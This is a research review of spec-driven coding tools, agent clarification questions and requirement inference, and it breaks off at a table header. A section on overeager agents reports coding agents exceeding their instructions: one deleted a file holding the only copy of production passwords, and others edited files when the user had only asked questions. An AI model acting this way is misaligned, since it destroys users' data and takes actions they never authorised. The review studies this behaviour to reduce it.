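In spec-driven development, a coding agent drafts a specification from the user's request, and the user corrects it before the agent writes any code. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, compared three tools for this and found that the term's definition was still in flux, but that it generally meant writing the documentation first.

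Correcting a draft suits people who recognise a good answer more easily than they can describe one, like the participant in the GATE email task. But a specification needs far more detail than a short request contains, so the agent has to guess much of the first draft, and the method works only if the user notices the wrong guesses.

### Spec Kit and Kiro

Spec Kit is an open-source toolkit that GitHub has connected to 30 coding tools. GitHub's *Quick Start Guide* describes a full path for production features and a shorter one for smaller features.

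| Step | What it does | File | On the short path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Sets principles for the whole project, such as validating all user input | constitution.md | No |
| Specify | Describes what to build and why | spec.md | Yes |
| Clarify | Asks about anything underspecified | Updates spec.md | No |
| Plan | Sets out the technology and architecture | plan.md | Yes |
| Checklist | Lists checks on the quality of the requirements | A checklist file | No |
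| Tasks | Breaks the work into ordered tasks | tasks.md | Yes |
| Analyze | Looks for conflicts and gaps across spec.md, plan.md and tasks.md | None | No |
| Implement | Carries out the tasks | The code | Yes |
| Converge | Compares the code with the documents and adds any missing tasks | Updates tasks.md | Yes |

Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, divides the work similarly. According to its *Move beyond AI coding to agentic engineering*, Kiro turns a prompt into requirements, an architectural design and a sequence of tasks, which several agents carry out in parallel.

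Keeping the requirements in spec.md and the design in plan.md helps with review, because a client can judge whether the spec describes the right product but usually needs a developer to judge the plan.

### How Spec Kit writes requirements and marks gaps

Each requirement in spec.md has a number and begins "System MUST" or "Users MUST be able to", followed by one capability. Pygentic-AI's *Feature Specification* (2026), one project's copy of the template, also has acceptance scenarios in the form "Given [initial state], When [action], Then [expected outcome]". A developer can turn these scenarios into acceptance tests.

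When the agent doesn't know something, it can leave a marker in the sentence. One example in the template is "System MUST retain user data for [NEEDS CLARIFICATION: retention period not specified]".

The agent may use at most three of these markers per specification, according to skills.sh's *speckit-specify*, a shared copy of the instructions for the Specify step. They are for choices that matter a lot, have several reasonable readings and lack a sensible default. If the agent finds more than three, it keeps the most critical and guesses the rest. Questions about scope take priority, followed by security and privacy, then user experience, then technical details. The agent is supposed to list its guesses in a section called Assumptions.

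The instructions and the template conflict on which details need a marker. The template's two examples of marked details, the login method and the retention period, are both on the instructions' list of details to fill in without asking. Marking at least the retention period seems right, since a wrong guess about how long to keep customers' data could break privacy law.

The Clarify step allows five more questions. *speckit-clarify*, a shared copy of its instructions, works as follows.

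1. The agent checks the specification against ten categories, such as data, error handling and outside services, and rates each one clear, partial or missing.
2. It drafts up to five questions. If more than five categories remain open, it chooses those with the highest impact multiplied by uncertainty.
3. It asks one question at a time. The user picks from two to five options or answers in at most five words.
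4. The agent recommends an answer, which the user can accept by typing "yes".
5. After each answer, the agent logs the question and answer in spec.md, rewrites the affected requirement and removes anything that now contradicts it.
6. It stops when it has resolved the critical gaps, when the user says they are done, or after five questions. It then lists what remains open.

Multiplying impact by uncertainty roughly accounts for how much an answer matters to the work, a factor that OPEN's calculation leaves out. The instructions include no method for estimating either quantity, so the quality of the ranking depends on the model's judgement.

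The two steps together allow eight questions before planning, although the user can run Clarify again. Eight may be plenty for a single feature, but raising the limit from 8 to 16 questions considerably improved the pass rate for the whole programs in ICAE-Bench.

### One feature from request to approval

GitHub's running example is Taskify, a task board for five predefined users: a product manager and four engineers. Users can comment on tasks and move them between columns. The first version has no login. GitHub suggests using the Clarify step to settle, among other things, what each user may do with comments. The wording below is invented but follows Spec Kit's rules.

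The user asks for a way to add and delete comments on task cards. The agent drafts a specification and marks one gap, which is who can delete a comment. It offers three options: only the comment's author, the author and the product manager, or anyone. It recommends the first as the safest, but the user chooses the second.

| | First draft | Revised draft |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Users MUST be able to delete comments [NEEDS CLARIFICATION: their own or anyone's?] | Only the author of a comment and the product manager MUST be able to delete it |
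| Acceptance scenario | Given a card with a comment, when a user deletes the comment, then it disappears | Given a comment by one engineer, when another engineer opens the card, then no delete button appears |
| Assumption | Deletion is permanent | The user has confirmed that deletion is permanent |

The last row changed in the Clarify step. The agent asked whether people should be able to restore deleted comments and recommended against it, and the user typed "yes".

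The user then reads the revised draft, ticks the items on the checklist and tells the agent to build. The new requirement is clear and easy to test, but Taskify has no login, so nothing stops an engineer from acting as the product manager and deleting anyone's comments. The user might notice this when reading the whole specification, but probably not when checking only the changed line. The Analyze step might also catch the conflict, but the short path leaves it out.

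### Where a person has to approve

GitHub's launch post, *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025), tells users to check the document at every phase for omissions and for anything they didn't want: "The AI generates the artifacts; you ensure they're right." In practice, users mostly approve a document by running the next command.

The only explicit gate comes just before coding, when the Implement step reads the checklists and asks the user whether to go ahead if any box is unchecked. The agent maintains the built-in checklist while it drafts and clarifies the specification. For checklists produced by the Checklist step, GitHub leaves it to the reviewer to decide whether each item is satisfied.

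The short path has no Checklist step, so the only list is normally the one the agent maintains. If the agent is satisfied with its own specification, it can tick every box, and the user will then get no questions at the gate. GitHub's *Reference* explains that teams wanting firmer control can build their own sequence of steps with human checkpoints.

Kiro's home page shows a list of unchecked tasks with a button labelled "Run all tasks". The button gives the user a clear moment to stop and read the tasks, but also makes it easy to run them unread.

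### Agent4RE with and without feedback

*Agent4RE* (Tang, Li and Runkler, 2026) tests what a round of review adds to a system that writes specifications. It compares three versions that begin in the same way: one with no feedback, one with self-review and one with human feedback.

1. An orchestrator agent summarises the user's short description of a project.
2. An interviewer agent questions a stakeholder agent, which answers from the summary and its own general knowledge. The interviewer decides when to stop, with a limit of ten rounds.
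3. The interviewer writes a report, and a generator agent turns it into a first specification that follows a standard template.

In the versions with feedback, a refactoring agent then turns comments on the draft into instructions for improving it, with attention to ambiguity, completeness and consistency. The generator rewrites the document accordingly:

Dₖ₊₁ = G(Dₖ, R(Dₖ, Fₐ, Fₕ))

Here Dₖ is the document after k revisions, R is the refactoring agent and G is the generator. Fₐ is the agents' comments and Fₕ is the human reviewers' comments. The self-review version has only Fₐ, the human-feedback version has both, and each went through one revision.

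Tang and colleagues collected 50 real specifications, averaging about 20 pages, and had annotators write a short project description for each. The system had to produce a full specification from each description alone. Three software engineers then rated each result from 1 to 4, considering its quality and how well it matched the original.

| Method | Rating with GPT-5 | Average over eight models |
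|---|---|---|
| Tailored prompts without agents | 2.13 | 1.81 |
| Agent4RE, no feedback | 2.92 | 2.48 |
| Agent4RE, self-review | 3.12 | 2.61 |
| Agent4RE, human feedback | 3.29 | 2.74 |

Most of the improvement over plain prompting came before any feedback. On a four-point scale, self-review added an average of 0.13 points, and human comments added another 0.13. These gains are small, and Tang and colleagues don't report whether they are statistically significant. In their ratings, the two versions with feedback scored about 0.8 points higher than plain prompting. The lead over iReDev, an earlier multi-agent system, was only about 0.2 points with self-review and 0.3 with human feedback, although the paper reports it as about 0.8 too.

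The people who gave feedback could see the original specification. Tang and colleagues limited them to short bullet points and general hints about structure, but they could still tell what was missing. Real clients have no such document, but they can correct the content in as much detail as they like, so human feedback could help more or less in practice than it did in this study.

Self-review may produce a better-looking document that is further from what the client wanted. With GPT-4o, one measure of how close the draft was in meaning to the original fell from 0.414 to 0.307 after self-review, even though the engineers rated the revised drafts slightly higher. Human feedback raised the figure to 0.392. With GPT-5, it fell from 0.370 to 0.319 and did not recover. Tang and colleagues suggest that models asked to improve a document make deliberate changes that shift its meaning.

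Scores from model judges barely reflected the benefit of human feedback. When GPT-5 graded the specifications it had helped write, it gave the three versions 2.76, 2.82 and 2.78. A team that relied on such a judge might conclude that human review was not worthwhile.

In the versions without human feedback, a person provides only the short description. Unlike ReqElicitGym's simulated user, the stakeholder agent has no hidden list of requirements, so it makes up whatever the description leaves out. Its answers may be sensible for a typical project, but an interview between two models can't reveal what this client wants.

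### Company experts and two rounds of feedback

Reviewers in companies have no correct version to check a draft against. Sami, Zhang and colleagues (*Bridging Humans and LLMs*, *e-Informatica*, 2026) studied nine professionals at two software consultancies, an energy provider and a logistics firm. The participants used GPT-4o agents, in roles such as AI strategist and compliance officer, to draft requirements for their companies' plans to adopt AI.

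Participants could approve, change or delete each requirement, or ask for clarification. If a participant wasn't satisfied, the system resent the original task to the agents with their previous output and the participant's comments. Six of the nine participants approved the requirements after two rounds.

At the logistics firm, the agents gave one participant 21 requirements. Over the feedback rounds, the participant removed a duplicate, merged four that overlapped and added missing context, which left 16.

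Some revisions made vague statements more specific. One draft called for practices to ensure "ethical and legal AI use". A reviewer asked for a reference to the relevant regulations, and the new version named the EU AI Act and the company's own ethical standards. An agent with access to the company's documents could have looked these up before asking anyone.

In another case, the first draft called for a "structured AI adoption framework", and the reviewer asked for a measurable outcome. The revised requirement is for the framework to define "key milestones and measurable outcomes", but it doesn't name any. A reviewer who is skimming could easily accept this because it repeats the comment's wording.

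Nine participants rated how well the requirements reflected their intent at 3.67 out of 5 before feedback and 4.11 after it. Their rating for clarity fell from 4.00 to 3.67. Added detail can make a sentence more accurate but harder to read, though with so few people either change could easily be due to chance.

The study has no comparison group, and the participants gave both sets of ratings after using the system. Sami and colleagues also chose companies that were accessible and already interested in AI. Two rounds is therefore a reasonable first guess at how much review a modest document needs. But approval only shows when people were willing to stop revising, and the study didn't test whether the approved requirements led to better plans.

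Participants also saw problems with scale. One said the system lost focus on larger concepts, and another said that once there were more than a hundred requirements, it became hard to group them and remove duplicates.

### Approval without careful reading

The main objection to agent-drafted specifications is that people will approve them without reading them properly. Agents can write long documents quickly and cheaply. With GPT-5 and self-review, Agent4RE produces a specification of roughly 4,700 tokens in about 34 seconds, for 13 cents. That is about 3,500 words, which takes about a quarter of an hour to read, and longer if the reader checks each requirement against what they need. A busy client may read the first page, find it sensible and approve the rest without reading it.

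The experiment by Zheng and colleagues gives the strongest support for this worry: answering clarifying questions made people less careful with the assistant's replies. Those replies were much shorter than a specification, so the finding may not apply exactly. But a user who has just answered eight questions about a feature has the same reason to assume that the agent understood. Neither Tang and colleagues nor Sami and colleagues planted errors in the drafts to see how many their reviewers would catch.

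Even a careful reader may not be able to tell which parts the agent guessed. A requirement that begins "System MUST" looks the same whether the client asked for the feature or the agent added it. Precise figures are especially misleading. Spec Kit's instructions require measurable success criteria, and one of their examples is that users can complete a checkout in under three minutes. If the client never mentioned a time limit, the agent has to invent one, and the figure will look like a considered choice.

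Some of Spec Kit's rules make this worse. The built-in checklist checks that no clarification markers remain, which is sensible if the user has answered the questions, but the agent can also remove a marker by guessing. Because the limit is three markers, the agent has to guess when it finds more gaps than that. The Assumptions section is meant to record these guesses, but it is separate from the requirements that depend on them. The agent also recommends answers, and when a user replies "yes", the log doesn't show whether they thought about the question or were in a hurry.

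Defenders of the method can reply that the draft should be short and mark its assumptions. For Taskify, the agent could show only the handful of requirements about comments and label each one as stated by the user, confirmed in an answer or assumed by the agent, so the user would know which to check first. Spec Kit already logs every answer in the Clarify step and lists assumptions, so it would mainly need to put the labels next to the requirements.

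The evidence for this reply is indirect. The company experts found duplicates, omissions and vague wording when they reviewed requirements of a sentence or two each, but nobody in that study reviewed a long, unmarked document for comparison. Several experts also wanted to see the reasons behind the system's decisions, and one said hidden priority scores undermined trust. A direct test would give two groups the same specification with the same planted errors, mark the assumptions for only one group, and count the errors each group found.

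Labels could also backfire by encouraging people to skip everything not marked as a guess. An agent can label only the guesses it knows it has made, and some errors involve no guess. In the Taskify example, the user did ask for a board without a login and did choose who could delete comments. Both requirements would carry the most trustworthy labels, yet the specification would still let any engineer delete everyone's comments.

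## Requirements that the user does not know about

A user can check a specification carefully, answer every question honestly and still leave out an essential requirement, because the reason for it is in a file they have never opened. In SWE-Clar, the simulated client had the complete requirements, so the agent only had to ask the right questions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, study cases where the client doesn't have the answers. Their benchmark, TiGanEval, tests whether an agent can find the missing requirements in the project itself.

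The main example is a checkout that keeps timing out. The owner asks the agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". This makes sense if a timeout means the payment failed, but the request logs show that most of these payments went through and only the response got lost. A simple retry would charge those customers twice. The owner doesn't want that, but has no reason to mention it without having read the logs.

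### Stated, inferred and true requirements

Liu and colleagues distinguish three sets of requirements. The true requirements are what the finished work must satisfy for the task to succeed. In this example, each order must lead to exactly one charge. The stated requirements are what the user asks for, based on a partial and possibly mistaken understanding of the project. Here, the user asks for a retry. The inferred requirements are the agent's estimate of the true ones, which starts from the instruction and should improve as the agent learns more.

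An agent can discover the true requirements either after it delivers the software or before. In the first case, the agent delivers a simple retry, customers pay twice, and the owner notices and sends a new instruction. In the second, the agent reads the payment records before it delivers anything, finds the existing charges, and builds a retry that checks for them. Liu and colleagues call the ability to do this outcome alignment. Correcting the software after delivery may produce the same result, but only after the software has failed in use.

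### How TiGanEval works

TiGanEval has 64 tasks, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research, such as machine-learning experiments and studies of devices. Each task has five true requirements, which an agent can discover from the code, the records or experiments. The opening instruction covers none of the five in 39% of tasks, one in 50% and two in the rest. A team of AI agents drafted the tasks by taking fully specified ones and removing what a plausible owner wouldn't know. Human experts then tested and repaired every task.

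In one task, an owner called Marek wants a nightly check that a company's services still have their approved settings. He explains that reordering the settings shouldn't count as a difference. He doesn't say what should happen when a problem clears up and later returns, but recorded runs in the project folder show that a returning problem gets a new entry. He also wants a compliance score but doesn't say which services count towards it. That information is in the README file.

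An attempt at a task goes as follows.

1. The agent receives the instruction and the project folder. It can read and edit files, replay recorded runs, run experiments and question the owner, played by GPT-5.6 Terra. If a question goes beyond what the owner knows, the simulated owner says so and tells the agent to find out from the project.
2. The agent submits its work, and hidden tests check the five requirements.
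3. If any requirement fails, the owner learns of one practical consequence, such as a double charge, and writes a new message about it. Neither the owner nor the agent sees the test results.
4. The agent revises its work and submits again, up to four times in total.

Liu and colleagues compare three conditions. In the literal condition, the prompt tells the agent to treat the owner's messages as the complete specification and infer nothing beyond them. In the partial condition, the agent gets the same incomplete instruction, but the prompt describes the messages as evidence and tells the agent to investigate. The full condition uses the same prompt as the partial condition, but the instruction states all five requirements and the agent can submit only once.

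### What the models delivered

The table shows the share of tasks in which the work met all five requirements.

| Model | Literal, first submission | Partial, first submission | Partial, within four submissions | Full, one submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.6% | 4.7% | 28.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 3.1% | 23.4% | 60.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.1% | 21.9% | 59.4% | 75.0% |
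| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 10.9% | 28.1% | 62.5% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 18.8% | 25.0% | 60.9% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9.4% | 10.9% | 31.3% | 78.1% |
| MiMo v2.6 Flash | 6.3% | 18.8% | 45.3% | 82.8% |

On the first submission, the success rates of these eight frontier models were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction than with the full one. Four smaller open models did badly even with full information, so their results are weak evidence about inference.

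The loss is smaller for individual requirements, at 23 to 43 points. With the partial instruction, the eight models met 42% to 69% of the requirements on the first submission, although the instructions covered only about 14%. Some of this is ordinary competence, since agents in the literal condition met 26% to 50%. To separate that competence from what the models worked out for themselves, we can calculate how much of the gap between the literal and full conditions each model closed. Kimi K3 closed 59%, or (68.8 − 34.7) / (92.2 − 34.7), and GPT-5.6 Luna closed 27%, the lowest of the eight. Liu and colleagues describe outcome alignment as "broadly missing", which is fair for whole tasks but understates how much the better models worked out for themselves. An agent in ordinary use would get neither the literal nor the partial prompt, so its results might fall between the two.

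With a partial instruction, the best first-submission success rate was 40% in software engineering and 8% in research. Liu and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because broken software tends to show an error when the agent runs it, while an experiment that lacks a proper control still runs normally. The agent has to learn from the records that a control is necessary.

### What the owner's complaints fixed

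Feedback helped a great deal. Kimi K3's success rate rose from 21.9% to 59.4% over four submissions, but no model did as well as it had with full information. The design makes this difficult because four submissions allow only three complaints, each about a single failed requirement. An agent that meets one of the five requirements at first and then fixes exactly what the owner reports will finish with four. In Marek's task, GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded on its fourth submission only because one of its repairs also met a requirement that nobody had mentioned.

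Such unprompted progress was rare. After the first submission, the models satisfied at most 17.6% of the remaining requirements before the owner complained about them. Complaints didn't reliably lead to fixes either. Of the requirements behind a complaint, 45% passed at the next submission, 15% passed at the one after that, and 40% failed at both. The same models satisfied 84% of the requirements in that last group when the instruction stated them in full, so they usually failed because they didn't understand what the complaint implied.

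A complaint describes a symptom, and the agent has to work out the rule behind it. In one task, the owner reported that a program sometimes finished reading a response without releasing its network connection. The broader rule was that the program must release the connection exactly once, whether the reading finishes, fails or stops partway. An agent may fix and test only the reported case, then conclude that the problem is solved.

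### Planning first did not help

Agents that start coding before they understand the project should do better if they have to investigate first. Liu and colleagues tested this with a plan mode, in which the agent could read files, run experiments and question the owner, but couldn't edit anything until it had written a plan.

| Model | Tasks fully correct, without and with plan mode | Requirements met, without and with plan mode |
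|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.1% / 3.1% | 41.6% / 45.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 21.9% / 17.2% | 68.8% / 55.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.0% / 21.9% | 66.3% / 55.0% |

Plan mode didn't raise the success rate of any of the three models. Each fall in the number of fully correct tasks was only two or three tasks and could be chance, but the drops of 11 and 14 points in requirements met are much larger than the usual variation between runs. The agents often stopped investigating too early, wrote a plan that covered only some of the requirements and then carried it out. An agent that investigates while it builds has more chances to find evidence it missed earlier.

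In the experiment, the agent went straight from writing its plan to carrying it out, and the owner never saw the plan. The experiment therefore doesn't test plan modes in which a person reviews the plan.

### Why the runs failed

Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed runs from the partial condition, covering all 12 models, and gave each one a main cause.

| Main cause | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent made up a rule where the project documented a different one | 25 |
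| The agent's own replay showed the violation, but it never fixed it | 21 |
| The agent fixed the reported case but not the rule behind it | 11 |
| The agent followed the owner's mistaken belief although the records contradicted it | 10 |
| The agent never ran the check that would have settled the question | 5 |
| A repair broke something that had worked | 4 |
| The agent broke down, for example by repeating the same call | 24 |

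The first five causes, which account for 72 runs, are failures to find or use evidence. The agent had often already produced or seen the evidence it needed. In the 21 runs where a replay showed the fault, more searching alone would not have helped much. Comparing each replay with the current list of requirements before submitting would have helped more. Most of the breakdowns came from the small open models.

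The largest group partly depends on how one defines a true requirement. Every reasonable shop owner wants to charge customers only once, but whether a returning fault gets a new entry or reopens the old one is more a matter of convention, and another company might reasonably choose differently. An agent should follow the convention it finds in the project, but breaking it is less serious than charging someone twice. TiGanEval counts each as one failed requirement.

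### How often first instructions leave something out

Liu and colleagues had annotators read 100 randomly chosen coding sessions from *SWE-chat*. In 56 of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. The annotators judged that an agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added later in those sessions.

For the second figure, the annotators judged whether the agent could have inferred each requirement from everything that had happened before the user stated it, including error messages and the results of the agent's own work. The figure therefore doesn't show that an agent could have anticipated half of the missing requirements before it started. The annotators also knew which requirement was coming, which makes the clues easier to spot. The finding supports checking work against the evidence throughout a project more than it supports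 a longer investigation at the start.

Liu and colleagues' finding also seems to conflict with that of Jiang and colleagues, who traced most of the late requirements they could classify in the same collection to users' preferences. But Jiang and colleagues examined what prompted a requirement, while Liu and colleagues examined whether an agent could have predicted it. An agent can sometimes predict a preference, for example if the user has already rejected two long function names.

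Agents in these sessions rarely checked with the user. Claude Code, the most common agent in *SWE-chat*, stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it or objected to its work after about half of their prompts. The developers may not be typical, because they chose to share their sessions publicly.

### A stated goal as evidence

The idea that an instruction is evidence of a goal comes from earlier work on robots. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot share a reward. The reward depends on a number, θ, that only the human knows. The robot has to infer θ from what the human does, and it gains nothing by following an instruction in a way that the human would dislike.

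Their example is about making office supplies. If someone makes p paperclips and q staples, both players receive:

reward = θ × p + (1 − θ) × q

The number θ represents the human's preference. A value near 1 means the human mostly wants paperclips, and a value near 0 means mostly staples. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot can then make 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the robot starts with no idea of θ but knows that the human will make two staples if θ is below ⅓, two paperclips if it is above ⅔, and one of each otherwise.

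If the human makes two staples, θ could be anything from 0 to ⅓, with an average of ⅙. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot should act as if this average were the true value. Ninety staples are then worth ⅚ × 90 = 75, while 50 of each are worth 50, so the robot makes 90 staples. If the human makes one of each, the average is ½. Ninety of either kind are then worth 45, so the robot makes 50 of each. A robot that copied the human would reach similar decisions here, but the reasoning also applies when the robot's best action looks nothing like the human's.

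The human also has a reason to choose actions that inform the robot. Suppose that θ is 0.49, so staples are very slightly better. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But the robot might then make 90 staples, worth 45.9, when 50 of each would be worth 50. Making one of each loses the human 0.02 at first, but gains about 4 if it leads the robot to make 50 of each.

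This theory assumes that the human knows the goal and that both players can see the state of the world. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) allows for a human who sometimes chooses badly, but the human still has full information. The shop owner knows the goal, which is not to charge anyone twice, but lacks full information because they are wrong about what happens when a payment times out.

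Inverse reward design comes closer to the owner's situation. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, consider a designer who writes a reward function, a formula that scores a robot's behavior, with only certain situations in mind. The robot treats the formula as evidence of what the designer wants. In simplified notation, if the designer's true goal is g and they had environment M in mind, the probability that they write formula s is:

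P(s given g and M) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the average value, judged by the true goal g, of the behavior that formula s produces in M. A higher β means that the robot assumes a more careful designer. The robot then uses Bayes's rule to work backwards from the formula to the goal:

P(g given s and M) ∝ P(s given g and M) × P(g)

*Inverse Reward Design* gives the example of a designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer never thinks about lava, so the reward formula they write doesn't penalise it. Under the designer's real goal, lava could be harmless or disastrous. The formula works equally well under both possible goals in the lava-free environment the designer had in mind, so the designer was equally likely to write it under either. A robot that thought the two goals equally probable before seeing the formula therefore still does afterwards.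 Suppose a shortcut across lava gains 2 points if lava is harmless and loses 100 if it isn't. A robot that takes the formula literally crosses the lava, while one that plans for the worst plausible goal goes around. In simulations, robots that reasoned this way entered lava less often.

The same reasoning applies to the checkout. The owner asked for a retry with failed payments in mind, and for those a simple retry is fine whether or not the owner objects to double charges. The instruction is therefore not evidence of what the owner wants when a payment succeeds but no response arrives. A literal agent would take the instruction as permission to charge again, but an agent can easily infer from its general knowledge of shop owners that this one would object.

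The simulations used small grid maps and no human designers. Like cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the theory assumes that the right goal exists before the robot starts. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, describes this goal as something the designer "knows implicitly". The theory doesn't cover wants that have yet to form.

### Doing more than the user asked

An agent that acts on inferred requirements may overstep. For example, when asked to fix one page, it could infer that the owner would like the whole site to match and rewrite files that nobody asked it to change. If an agent follows requests literally, the user can at least predict the limits of what it will do.

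Agents already act outside their users' instructions. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) collects 44 real cases in which agents exceeded the scope of an instruction. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that agents made unintended changes to code in up to 59% of cases on tests that required them to write a single function. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), Tang, Chen and colleagues studied 20,574 real sessions and found that developers objected less often over time, but a growing share of their objections concerned violated constraints.

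*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user asking an agent to tidy a folder. The folder contains two junk files, two project files and an old-looking file with the only copy of a shop's production passwords. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest, but Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files.

Qu and colleagues call an action overeager if the request doesn't authorise it, "explicitly or implicitly", and it changes something or reads sensitive data. Deciding what a request implicitly authorises takes the same kind of inference that TiGanEval rewards. The agent that deleted the passwords assumed too much about what counts as junk and didn't infer enough about what the owner needs to keep. Telling it to be more literal might not have prevented the deletion, since "tidy up" doesn't say what to delete.

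Clear limits help when the user can state them. On matched tasks, Claude Code overstepped in 0% of runs when the prompt said what it was allowed to touch and in 17.1% when it didn't. But users won't think to protect a file they have forgotten about, such as one that contains passwords.

Agents can treat a question as an instruction. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, continued 100 real coding sessions with a simulated user who asked only questions, such as why a piece of code was slow. Kimi K3 edited files in 31 of the sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one session, the user asked why the agent handled errors a certain way, and Kimi K3 agreed with the implied criticism and changed three files. A person who checked ten of the verdicts disagreed with three because the agent had edited only comments or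 documentation. Across all the scenarios Lim and Neo tried, most runs showed no overreach.

Kimi K3 also met more requirements than GPT-5.6 Terra in TiGanEval's partial condition (69% against 51%). Two models are too few to show a trade-off, but a readiness to act on hints could plausibly cause both results. TiGanEval can't settle this because it scores only the five requirements, so adding unwanted features doesn't lower an agent's score unless they break the ones it checks.

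### Proposing the inference and asking the user to confirm it

An agent can confirm an inferred requirement with the user before acting on it. For example, an agent adding payment retries to a checkout could write: "The logs show that most timed-out payments went through. I plan to check for an existing charge before retrying. Is that right?" The checkout's owner didn't know that the payments went through, but once the agent tells them, they can easily say whether they want to charge people twice.

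"Inverse Reward Design" makes a similar prediction. Its cautious robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including things the designer would like, such as a giant pot of gold. The paper suggests that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to handling mistaken goals.

Some evidence suggests that stopping to ask reduces overstepping. In the tests by Qu and colleagues, OpenHands, an agent program that asks before it continues, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. Three more permissive programs did so in 5.4% to 27.7%. With Sonnet 4.6 alone, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7%, depending on the program. The programs differ in other ways too, so asking first may not explain the whole gap.

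Answering questions can make people less careful reviewers, as Zheng and colleagues found, so an agent shouldn't ask the user to confirm everything. If an inferred requirement, such as checking for an existing charge, only makes the requested work safer and no reasonable owner would object, the agent can build it in and mention it in its summary. Suppose the same logs show that some customers got tired of waiting, paid again by hand and were never refunded. The agent might infer, perhaps correctly, that the owner would want to pay them back, but sending refunds goes well beyond adding a retry and is hard to undo. The agent should show the owner a list of these customers and wait for an answer.

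Asking an owner to confirm a rule won't correct an agent's misreading of the evidence if the owner doesn't know the requirement either. In the TiGanEval runs where agents made up their own rules, they could have proposed those rules to such an owner and received confident approval. A proposal should therefore include the log entries or line of documentation it is based on, so that the owner can check the evidence as well as the agent's conclusion.

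## Wants that form during the conversation

The owner of the failing checkout could judge the agent's proposal because they already knew they didn't want to charge anyone twice. Someone who asks for help with a personal essay may have no such goal in mind, and the agent can't find one in a log or file. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *DiscoverLLM* that an AI assistant should then help the person form a view instead of asking for one, and they trained models to do this.

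In one example, a user asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson, and the assistant writes one in a neutral, formal tone. The user feels it isn't right but can't say why, and suggests "maybe a unique tone?" The assistant asks what kind of unique tone, but the user doesn't know. It then writes a highly emotional version, which is too much, and a milder one, which is too distant. After several more turns, the user realises that they want something personally revealing but emotionally restrained. Seeing drafts in the wrong tone helped them work this out, while the assistant's question didn't.

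### A simulated user who doesn't know yet

ReqElicitGym's simulated user can answer any question about an item on its hidden list. Kim and colleagues built a simulated user that often can't answer, because it hasn't yet discovered most of its wants. The wants form trees, from broad to specific, and each want is undiscovered, emerging or discovered.

1. At the start, the simulated user has discovered only a few broad wants. It can discover a more specific want only after the broader one above it.
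2. It can state only the wants it has discovered. It can hint at an emerging want, but if a want is undiscovered, it can say only that something feels wrong.
3. A draft reveals a want by satisfying it, and a question or suggestion reveals a want by raising it directly.
4. Near misses also help. Each want has a random threshold between 0 and 1, and each related alternative lowers it by 0.25. An alternative that takes it below zero moves the want up one state, from undiscovered to emerging or from emerging to discovered, and the threshold resets.

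Suppose the user wants a poem that includes an animal. In the tree, "a pet" is below "an animal", and "a cat" is below "a pet". The assistant writes a poem about a dog. A dog is a pet, so the user realises that they want a pet. The dog is also a near miss for "a cat", so it lowers that want's threshold, for example from 0.4 to 0.15.

If the assistant asks "What type of pet?", the user can't answer, and nothing changes. If it tries a rabbit, the second near miss lowers the threshold below zero, and the user can hint that they would like some other kind of pet. If it writes about a cat or asks "Would you prefer a cat?", the user discovers at once that they want a cat and can ask for one in the next message. Kim and colleagues' objection therefore applies to open questions, because in their simulation a question that names the right option works as well as a draft.

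To build the trees, a language model lists the features of a finished story, article or drawing, makes them gradually more general and arranges them in order. This produces an average of about 27 wants per piece. People who checked a sample of the links judged that 86% joined two wants about the same aspect of the work, and that in 85% of those the lower want was meaningfully more specific.

### Rewarding discovery

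In training, every reply earns one point for each want that it helps the user discover, minus a penalty for length:

reward = wants discovered − min(0.001 × max(0, tokens − 250), 1)

A reply of 650 tokens that reveals two wants scores 2 − 0.4 = 1.6. The penalty never exceeds 1, so it can't outweigh the reward for revealing one want.

Kim and colleagues had two models write competing replies at each turn and continued the conversation with whichever reply received the higher reward. They then trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, first to imitate the winning replies and then to prefer them over the losing ones. They trained one version of Qwen further on the reward itself.

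Their main rival was a model trained to ask. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, judge a reply by where the conversation is likely to go next. They simulate the following turns with a model playing the user, and average the result:

reward = average of (task success − length penalty + interactivity)

If a user is writing an article, an ordinary assistant might draft the conclusion straight away, while CollabLLM might first ask whether it should have the same engaging tone as the introduction. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. These are good results for people who can answer its questions. In training, the simulated user could always answer them because it was working towards an existing document, program or solution.

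### What the trained models achieved

Kim and colleagues tested the models on stories, news articles and drawings made with code. They used 100 examples of each and five turns per conversation. The table gives the percentage of wants discovered, leaving out those that every model found and those that none did. The DiscoverLLM rows show results for the most fully trained version of each model.

| Model | Stories | Articles | Drawings |
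|---|---|---|---|
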